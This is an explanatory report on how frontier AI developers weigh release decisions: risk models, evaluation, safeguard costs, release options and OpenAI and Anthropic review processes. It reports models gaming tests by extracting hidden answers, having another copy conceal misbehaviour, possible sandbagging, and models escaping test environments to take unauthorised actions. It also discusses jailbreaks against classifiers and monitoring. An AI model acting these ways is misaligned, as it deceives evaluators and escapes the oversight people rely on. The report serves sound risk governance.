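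The argument in this example works only while the model is bad at the task. Once the model can teach laboratory work well, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold against people determined to get around them, which is much harder to show. Buhl and colleagues say that researchers do not yet know how to show reliably that systems with much more dangerous abilities are safe. They also acknowledge critics who think safety cases create false confidence, as the Nimrod's did. Practitioners in other industries mostly believe that safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

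### Putting a probability on the harm

A numerical risk model estimates how much harm to expect. Righetti, who was also a senior author on the biology trial, built one from six quantities: how many people there are of each type, what share could make the virus, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. The estimates draw on past attacks, comparable events in other fields and expert interviews.

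Righetti first estimated that, without further help from AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack was 0.15%. For the second estimate, Righetti assumed that AI enabled another 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers plan. With no new safeguards, the chance rose to 1.0%. The number of people able to carry out an attack rose more steeply, from 89,000 to 981,000, but most of the additional people were of types that Righetti thought less likely to try. The increase in risk amounts to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

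Other forecasters have produced similar figures. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed Righetti's work and put the rise at 0.1% to 0.6%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if models gained several specified abilities. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the forecasters drew on much of the same limited evidence and the first group had seen Righetti's analysis.

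Supporters of such estimates can point out that the decision-maker has to weigh the risk against the benefits of release and the cost of safeguards, which is hard to do with a word like "moderate". On Righetti's figures, safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would lower the yearly chance from 1.0% to about 0.24%, while safeguards that removed half would lower it to about 0.58%. The decision-maker can then ask whether the better safeguards are worth a month's delay. Experts can also use numbers to see where they disagree. Two people who both call the risk "serious" may find that one expects ten times as many attempted attacks as the other. And a company that sets a threshold has already judged how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody has written down a number.

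Critics can reply that the inputs are mostly guesses. The 90% interval around Righetti's 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, and an executive may remember only the 1.0%. Attackers also adapt to defences, so their past behaviour is a poor guide. Righetti notes that analysts of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions even with similar models. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to support one.

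The biology trial offered a rare chance to check experts' forecasts against results. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many novices would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them, while the actual rates were 6.6% without and 5.2% with. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. But most forecasters overestimated how well novices with models would do, and the size of the error would have been hard to see if they had answered in words rather than numbers.

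The forecasters disagreed far more about the final outcome. A quarter of them put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. After seeing the trial's results, the 65 who answered again lowered their median only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Few of them seem to have based their estimate of the overall risk mainly on how well novices would do in a laboratory.

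On balance, probabilities seem useful for comparing options and for finding the assumptions that matter most. They are much less useful as a test that an AI model must pass. In one illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in 10 million (0.00001%) or more that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Righetti's interval for the risk without further AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. A risk model that imprecise could not show that a release adds less than 0.00001%.

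The same approach may work better where incidents are more common. Hacking, for example, produces enough incidents each year for analysts to check at least the estimated level of harm without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from that level, estimates how AI changes each factor, and compares the answers of human experts with those of language models.

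### One test, three results

Even a precise test result can depend on a debatable choice about scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that estimated the model's time horizon. A 50% time horizon of ten hours means that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about ten hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. The tasks involve software rather than biology, but the results of any automatically scored test could depend on scoring choices in the same way.

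METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts as cheating any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or to use a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
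|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Each of the three methods has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability that nobody observed. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

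METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not far beyond existing ones and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. They may well be right, but the decision-maker should know that they are not based on the time-horizon test.

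An executive who saw only "11.3 hours" would think that the evaluators had measured the model fairly precisely. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. You would stop trusting the scale. A better summary for the executive might read:

> Our main test did not give a usable measure of this model's ability on long software tasks. The result ranges from 11 hours to more than the test can measure, depending on how we count cheating. We think the model is close to existing ones, but we are judging from other evidence, some of which the developer supplied. The cheating is a concern in itself if staff will let the model work unsupervised. We can repair the tasks and test again if a firmer answer could change your decision.

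This puts the failure of the test first, separates the measurement from the judgement, and shows the executive what more time would achieve. The three figures and their intervals belong on the next page, for anyone who wants to check the reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A model that recognises a biology test could deliberately answer badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The result would still be a lower bound on the model's ability, but it might be too low to be useful. In a test of behaviour, a model could follow the rules only when it concluded that it was being observed.

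Analysts can check for this by comparing scores from different kinds of test, investigating results that are lower than the model's training would suggest, and reading the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The last method works only if that reasoning is honest. METR approved of OpenAI's policy of not training on the reasoning, because a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to hide its intentions.

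METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection, which would make a clean result hard to interpret. METR thinks outsiders cannot resolve this with an ordinary test before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

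## Which estimates of resources and alternatives should accompany it?

An estimate of resources is partly a check on the estimate of residual risk, which assumes that the safeguards will work as well after launch as they did in testing. Keeping them working takes computing power and people, and a company can run short of either. If a developer tests its classifier thoroughly but has too few staff to investigate what the classifier flags, the risk is higher than the executive thinks.

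The executive also needs to know what else the company could do with the model. A risk may look acceptable when the only other choice is to cancel the launch, but unnecessary if the company could remove most of it by releasing the model to vetted users first.

### What a release needs

Most of the published figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made after its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar work. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the resources Anthropic needs to screen conversations for help with weapons.

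| What the developer must supply | Unit | How to estimate it | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for customer traffic | Share of the computing power that serves the model | Run them in the background on real traffic before launch | 23.7% extra for Anthropic's first system, about 1% for a later one |
| Monitoring of AI agents inside the company | Share of the computing power used by the monitored work | Measure pilot runs for each type of work | Roughly 20% (OpenAI) |
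| Staff for enforcement and incidents | People on duty at each hour | Multiply expected alerts by the time each one takes | A 30-minute target for alerts, but no headcount (OpenAI) |
| Security work | Engineer-months, and weeks of other work lost | List the repairs and look up how long similar ones took | About 150 engineers, temporarily (Anthropic) |
| Evaluator time | Hours of testing, and calendar weeks | Start from how long past testers needed to find a serious flaw | 1,736 hours on one system (Cunningham and colleagues) |
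| Help for outsiders who must patch or prepare | Organisations to help, and weeks each one needs | Ask them | None in the company frameworks discussed below |

### Computing power

Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first system, which increased computing costs by 23.7%. According to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system would add about 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. An increase of 23.7% could change a product's price, but 1% probably would not.

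Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. The oldest used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer. The "exchange" design used one classifier on both together. The two-stage design screened every conversation with a classifier that takes little compute, then passed suspicious ones to a classifier that takes more. The final design replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses the model's internal activity and takes almost no compute to run.

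| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious flaws found by testers | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An analyst could have predicted the last saving with simple arithmetic. Let the compute needed to run the second-stage classifier on every conversation be 1. In the two-stage design, the first classifier uses about a third as much and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. If the probe's own compute is negligible and it passes on about 5.5%, the total falls to about 0.055. This is roughly an eighth as much, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

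Nearly all of the remaining cost comes from the conversations that the probe passes on, so the estimate could be wrong if their share changes. If a launch attracted many biology students and that share doubled to 11%, the cost of screening would nearly double. A decision-maker should therefore see the cost at a higher share as well as the average from a quiet month.

The saving is better established than the improvement in security. Testers found only one serious flaw in the final design, but they also made fewer attempts. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different models, and all the researchers worked for Anthropic.

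OpenAI's 20% figure is the computing power that monitoring adds, as a share of the computing power used by the work it monitors. The system monitors AI agents that use tools during training, evaluation and some internal use, and sends suspicious activity to increasingly powerful automated investigators. These follow long sequences of actions, which takes much more computing power than screening a chat. OpenAI says the amount varies substantially between types of work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company has not disclosed what share of its total computing power it monitors. If the share were 30%, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

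### People and time

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

A target like this makes it possible to estimate staffing. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. The number of reviewers on duty depends on the workload. Suppose a model handles a million conversations a day, the classifier blocks 0.05% of them, and staff investigate one blocked conversation in ten for 15 minutes each. That makes 50 investigations and 12.5 hours of work a day. One reviewer on duty could handle this if the cases were spread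 evenly, but not if half of them arrived in the same hour.

A budget that covered only automated monitors would have missed most of the trouble Anthropic had in spring 2026, when detection outgrew the staff needed to handle it. Its models learn partly by attempting practice tasks. The monitors flag tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and a person had to rule on each flag. Anthropic says that it was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and that problems began to appear faster than it could remove or fix them. In April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training for longer.

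Evaluator time is easy to underestimate too. The 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's final classifier design would have kept ten full-time testers busy for more than four weeks. In the oldest design, testers found four universal jailbreaks, each a single method that got detailed answers to all the dangerous test questions. These took 27 hours each on average, and the only one found in the exchange design took 100 hours. A plan that allows each tester 20 hours would probably miss many such attacks. Testers' skill also matters. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage design, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

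People outside the company also need time. The Frontier Model Forum includes support for outside defenders, such as sharing threat information or giving early warnings, among the usual safeguards. If a new model can find 200 serious flaws in widely used software, and the volunteers who maintain it can fix ten a week, they need 20 weeks. The developer can shorten this by paying for help or supplying draft fixes, but it should ask the maintainers first, because checking a draft may take them longer than writing their own fix.

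### What the companies' own rules require

None of three main published frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic sets out a duty to estimate these resources before a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the company's leadership responsible for "resourcing the implementation" of the framework. Before releasing a model with a dangerous ability, staff must prepare a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The report does not have to cover what the safeguards will cost to run or whether enough people are available to run them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, so this may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, commits it to having incident response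 teams and a security programme, but not to estimating the resources a particular release will need.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approves releases and must also oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". But the policy does not define "sufficient". It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering threats, test results, safeguards and whether the benefits justify the risks, but it does not list resources among the report's contents.

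Both companies may well prepare such estimates privately as part of budgeting. The Frontier Model Forum says that some developers use risk forecasts to plan when safeguards must be ready. The figures can go out of date quickly, since the computing overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23.7% to about 1% in roughly a year, but the test results already in the Safeguards Report go out of date just as fast. It would take little extra work to add a page on what each safeguard needs, what the company has and who will supply the rest.

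### Two shortfalls

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had never supplied the promised amount and had repeatedly refused the team's requests. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. (OpenAI's 20% for monitoring in 2026 is a separate figure.)

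The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. It had no public yearly schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was late. It also covered only 20% of the computing power the company had in 2023, so if that computing power grew tenfold, the full promised amount would be 2% of the new total. A useful commitment would state how much computing power is due each quarter and name someone who could stop other work to provide it.

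In early April 2026, Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The public learned of the transfer only on 31 August. If the engineers stayed for two months on average, the work took about 25 engineer-years, which nobody seems to have budgeted for.

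Even so, Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside companies. In July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside company mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. A resource estimate needs a complete list of the places where a model runs, including those that belong to other organisations, before anyone calculates how many engineers are required.

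### Other ways to handle the model

AI developers' frameworks require less than the analysis of alternatives done before the US military chooses a weapon. OpenAI's framework provides for its internal Safety Advisory Group to recommend different terms of release only when the group finds the planned safeguards inadequate. The group also tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leaders may therefore see no alternatives to an acceptable plan, even if a slightly slower release would be much safer.

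| Option | Can the company reverse it? | Information gained | Main cost | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Yes | Whatever the company uses the time to find out | Sales, and computing power reserved for the launch | Everyone, for a time |
| Vetted users only | Yes, by revoking access | How the model works for trusted users, but little about malicious ones | Identity checks, support and lost sales | Anyone the company does not admit, often smaller organisations |
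| Withheld features | Yes, by adding them later | How people use and misuse the rest | Testing a second version, and a less useful product | People who need those features |
| Internal use only | Partly, because the model's work remains in the company's systems | How the model behaves with the company's own staff | Monitoring and security without any sales | Everyone outside |
| Cancellation | Yes, if the company keeps the weights | Lessons for the next model | The sales that would have paid for training | Everyone |
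| Open weights | No | Detailed outside research, but the company sees little of the misuse | Little for the developer, possibly a lot for others | Few people, mainly those without suitable computers |

Comparing release options only by what the developer spends can be misleading. A company that publishes a model's weights does not have to screen conversations or investigate alerts, so open weights can look like the cheapest option. Hospitals, software maintainers and the police then pay to deal with misuse. A fair comparison would include at least rough estimates of their costs.

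The costs of using a model internally can be easy to overlook. OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost arises mainly inside the company, before any customer has access. A cancelled model also needs protection from theft for as long as the company keeps its weights.

The value of a delay depends on what the company does with the time. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attacks, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved. A request for six more weeks should come with a similar list of planned work and a date for each result.

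A company could launch a model without a certain feature, watch how people use the model, and prepare a new estimate before adding the feature. This works only if users cannot easily build the feature themselves. OpenAI's framework counts some changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, as new releases if they make the earlier reports out of date.

### From GPT-2 to trusted access

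OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019, it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and warned that people could use the model to produce misleading text in bulk. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it.

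OpenAI could not undo any step of the release because it published the weights, but starting with a small model limited how much it released irreversibly. In November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was modest reassurance, since OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers. Waiting to release the full-sized model also protected much less than it had in February, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own version in August.

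Developers in 2026 more often use trusted access, in which they run the model themselves and admit selected users. OpenAI lists tools for this, including identity checks, usage limits for each customer, and measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Developers can also give different users different versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against hacking, while partners with access to Mythos 5 use that model without them. Security companies can then do work that a strict filter would block, and the developer can cut off users who abuse their access.

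But a model can still take unauthorised actions when its user has been vetted. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to isolate them from the internet by default, state what each model may do and monitor it continuously. At the end of August, Anthropic was still preparing similar rules for Mythos 5 partners, who already had the model. A plan for trusted access should budget for these precautions as well as identity checks.

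Trusted access is also a poor test of how criminals would use a model, because the developer has tried to exclude them. A trial with 200 banks that passes without incident shows that the model is useful and that banks can use it safely. The developer still needs testers who behave like attackers before releasing the model to everyone.

### A model decision package

The page below is an illustration. The company, the model (called Heron) and all the figures are invented.

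> **Decision due 1 May: should we open Heron to all customers on 12 May?**
>
> The risk team wrote this page for the chief executive. The launch team checked the facts but did not edit the conclusions. Heron broke into 9 of 20 practice company networks, compared with 3 for our current model. An outside team spent 240 hours attacking Heron's safeguards and found one way around them. We have fixed it, but nobody has tested the fix. If we launch to all customers on 12 May, we think there is a 0.5% chance that Heron enables an attack costing over $1 billion in its first year. The true figure could plausibly be from 0.05% to 3%, mainly because we do not know how many attackers would use Heron.

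| Resource | What we need | What we will have on 12 May | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for screening | 3% of serving capacity, or 6% if flags double | 4% | None unless flags rise by more than a third |
| Reviewers | 10, to keep two on duty at all times | 7 | Three more finish training on 16 June |
| Security for the weights | 12 engineer-months | 12 | None |
| Test of the fix | Two weeks by the outside team | One week done | Result on 18 May |
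| Repairs by outsiders | 30 software maintainers must fix flaws that Heron found | 18 finished | The other 12 expect to finish by 9 June |

| Option | Chance of such an attack in the first year | Lost sales | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Everyone on 12 May | 0.5% | None | Some night-time alerts would wait until morning |
| B. 200 vetted security companies on 12 May, everyone on 16 June | 0.2% | $25m | Small companies wait five weeks |
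| C. Everyone on 12 May, without network tools | 0.3% | $15m | Customers might connect their own tools |
| D. Nobody until 16 June | 0.2% | $40m | Defenders cannot use Heron in the meantime |
| E. Cancel | Close to 0% | $400m | We lose the product |

> We prefer B because it carries about the same risk as D and costs less. The head of product prefers C because small customers would get access at once. Two days of testing, which we could finish before 1 May, would show how easily these customers could add their own tools. Under B, we would open Heron to everyone on 16 June only if the outside team found no new way around the safeguards, all ten reviewers were working and the maintainers had finished. We would suspend access if reviewers fell more than four hours behind. If you choose A, we ask you to record your reasons so that the board can compare them with what happens.

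## How does the analysis reach the person who decides inside a developer?

The invented page on Heron went straight from the risk team to the chief executive. At OpenAI and Anthropic, other people see the analysis first and can criticise it or ask for more work. OpenAI's staff report on each new frontier model before its release, while Anthropic's staff write their main report every three to six months, covering all of the company's released models, so a new model may come out months after the last report.

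### OpenAI's reports and reviewers

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives the job of reviewing the analysis to a Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, sets out a route with six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, with a note of anything that should affect how the group reads them.
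2. The advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff describe the planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report. They should also state the limitations of their own evidence.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and sends its recommendation and reasons to the company's leadership.
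5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive has designated, decides whether to release the model and accepts any risk that remains.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand more information. The board can reverse it.

At the fourth step, the group can express confidence in the safeguards and recommend release, ask for more tests of them, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different terms of release.

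With a model like Heron, the group could reasonably reach any of the three recommendations. The outside team would not finish testing the repaired safeguards until 18 May. A group that trusted the engineers could recommend launching to everyone on 12 May as planned. A more cautious group could ask to see the test result first, which would delay the launch by at least six days. A third could conclude that the safeguards were good enough for 200 vetted companies but not for the public. The chief executive would receive a different recommendation in each case, although the test results were the same. A summary that gave only the recommendation would not show how close the decision was.

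The second step also involves judgement. When a model scores above the chosen level, the group considers how reliable the tests were and what other evidence exists before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. This is sensible because scores can be badly misleading, but it means the decision depends partly on who is in the group.

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that only employees will use, if those agents are much more capable than earlier ones. A smaller model derived from one that OpenAI has already judged to be below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safeguards, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. In doubtful cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework applies. OpenAI also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases may need few new tests.

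### A second framework with a lower bar

In May 2026 OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers much smaller harms than its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also covers risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Heron's risk team estimated the chance of an attack costing over $1 billion. That risk would fall within the newer framework, but the damage could be far below the older one's threshold.

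The newer framework also commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations. The justification must include any foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. For Heron, the justification might depend on having ten trained reviewers, and the company would then have to reassess the risk if three of them left. A chief executive who has to sign such a document will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know the decision depended on the reviewers.

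OpenAI also promises to record the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and to publish its reasons for major releases. Neither framework specifically requires the chief executive to answer the group's objections in writing, as GAO recommended for Pentagon officials who decide not to use an independent estimate. Neither requires the group to record a minority view. If four of its seven members supported a release and three thought the safeguards were too weak, the board committee might learn only that the group was in favour.

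Employees can fill some of this gap. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, unless the material is highly sensitive, and may report a suspected breach of the framework. So an engineer who sees the company launch a model against the group's advice could report it. But this works only if an employee knows to ask and the summary arrives in time.

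For releases in the European Union, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee these risks. At least every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a model that customers will soon stop using, but the older model may stay on sale after the new one arrives.

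### Who chooses the advisers

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The chair makes the final decision if the group needs one. OpenAI says this arrangement balances continuity with fresh perspectives. It also means a member who objects to several launches may not get another term. The group is therefore closer to the "separate internal team" in the first section's table than to a board committee with its own staff.

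OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster", so its members cannot block a launch by failing to finish their review. The rule prevents deliberate delay, but it also lets an executive go ahead when the group is slow for a good reason, such as waiting for a test result.

The group depends in turn on the people who write the reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible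 for areas such as biology and hacking.

Specialists may well do better work when they sit with other specialists, but some risks cross subjects. The Preparedness Framework describes how a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's monitoring, and the company would then lose track of its other risks too. A biology team would have little reason to look for this. If nobody below the head of safety has the whole picture, she or the advisory group has to put it together from separate reports.

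Time pressure also affects the reports. When version 2 of the framework came out, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's chief of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". But automated tests can miss new kinds of ability, and if the Capabilities Report contains nothing unusual, the advisory group may not know to ask for a deep dive.

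### Reviews before launch day

The six steps mostly concern releases, but a company takes on some of the risk earlier. OpenAI began to describe reviews at earlier stages after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by attempting tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because models gain unexpected abilities as they improve, making it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

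OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in closed test environments | Containment without live internet access, and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Increasingly, the model's own good behaviour and limits on what it can do |
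| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | The same, with wider access |

The review before internal deployment is perhaps the most important of these, because OpenAI then loosens its containment and starts to depend more on how the model behaves. The analyst needs evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its abilities. Useful evidence would include how often the model tried to get around a restriction during training and how often the monitors detected it. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environments, which tests whether the containment would hold against the models it is meant for.

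OpenAI says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions at these stages, and that the board's committee may oversee them. That is weaker than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews the reports for every release in scope. The difference could be harmless, since many of the new decisions concern training, which the older framework mostly left out, and senior leaders could not examine every run. But a staff member could in effect decide alone to approve a risky run, without consulting the group.

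The rules are also changing. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" threshold. It was still preparing the new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company designated Astra its first Critical model on 1 September.

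### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report. Internal experts draft it, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, and the company informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors.

In the report, Anthropic weighs risks against benefits, while OpenAI's advisory group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. Anthropic's approach is broader and closer to the decision a chief executive faces, but it gives the writers more room to justify a release they already favour. If a report lists a possible cure for a disease among the benefits, a sceptical reader should ask whether patients would lose that benefit if the company waited two months.

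A report on all of the company's models lets its writers consider how the models add to each other's risks, and saves them from repeating the same analysis for every small upgrade. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that a developer might use a single analysis for a broad category of models.

The weakness of scheduled reports is that a model may be finished between them. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March, with the next due by 1 September, and finishes a much more capable model in June. The March report will not contain that model's test results, so the company relies on the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval, the system card published with the model, and any update it writes between reports. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its approach to such updates on individual models. For the June decision, a short update on what has changed since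 March would be more useful than the full report. It should list which of the March conclusions still hold and which nobody has rechecked.

In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It had used the extra days to get better performance out of the model, and it then lengthened the interval between rounds to six months so that staff would not have to rush. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Staff had disclosed this in their internal report, so the people deciding could at least have known that the scores might be too low.

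When tests cannot settle a question, the decision depends more on who makes the judgement and who can challenge it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It also wrote a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

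Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, and the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers help the trust find out about a problem but don't let it stop a launch. If the trust lost confidence in the company's leaders, it could use its power over board seats, but that would probably take much longer than a launch.

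Anthropic's staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy, and since February 2026 they have been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally helps an employee who suspects a test was inadequate but doesn't want to accuse a colleague.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the analysis | Staff who test the model and plan the safeguards | Internal experts |
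| Who advises or criticises | Safety Advisory Group | Other staff |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, through its general authority over the company |
| Who else follows the process | The board's Safety and Security Committee, and the Irish subsidiary's directors for the EU | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
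| How disagreement gets recorded | OpenAI keeps the advisory group's reasoning, but has no rule on minority views | Staff criticise the draft and can report suspected breaches separately |

### Other developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR surveyed the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Internal councils review the most serious risks at Google DeepMind, while senior leadership reviews them at Amazon.

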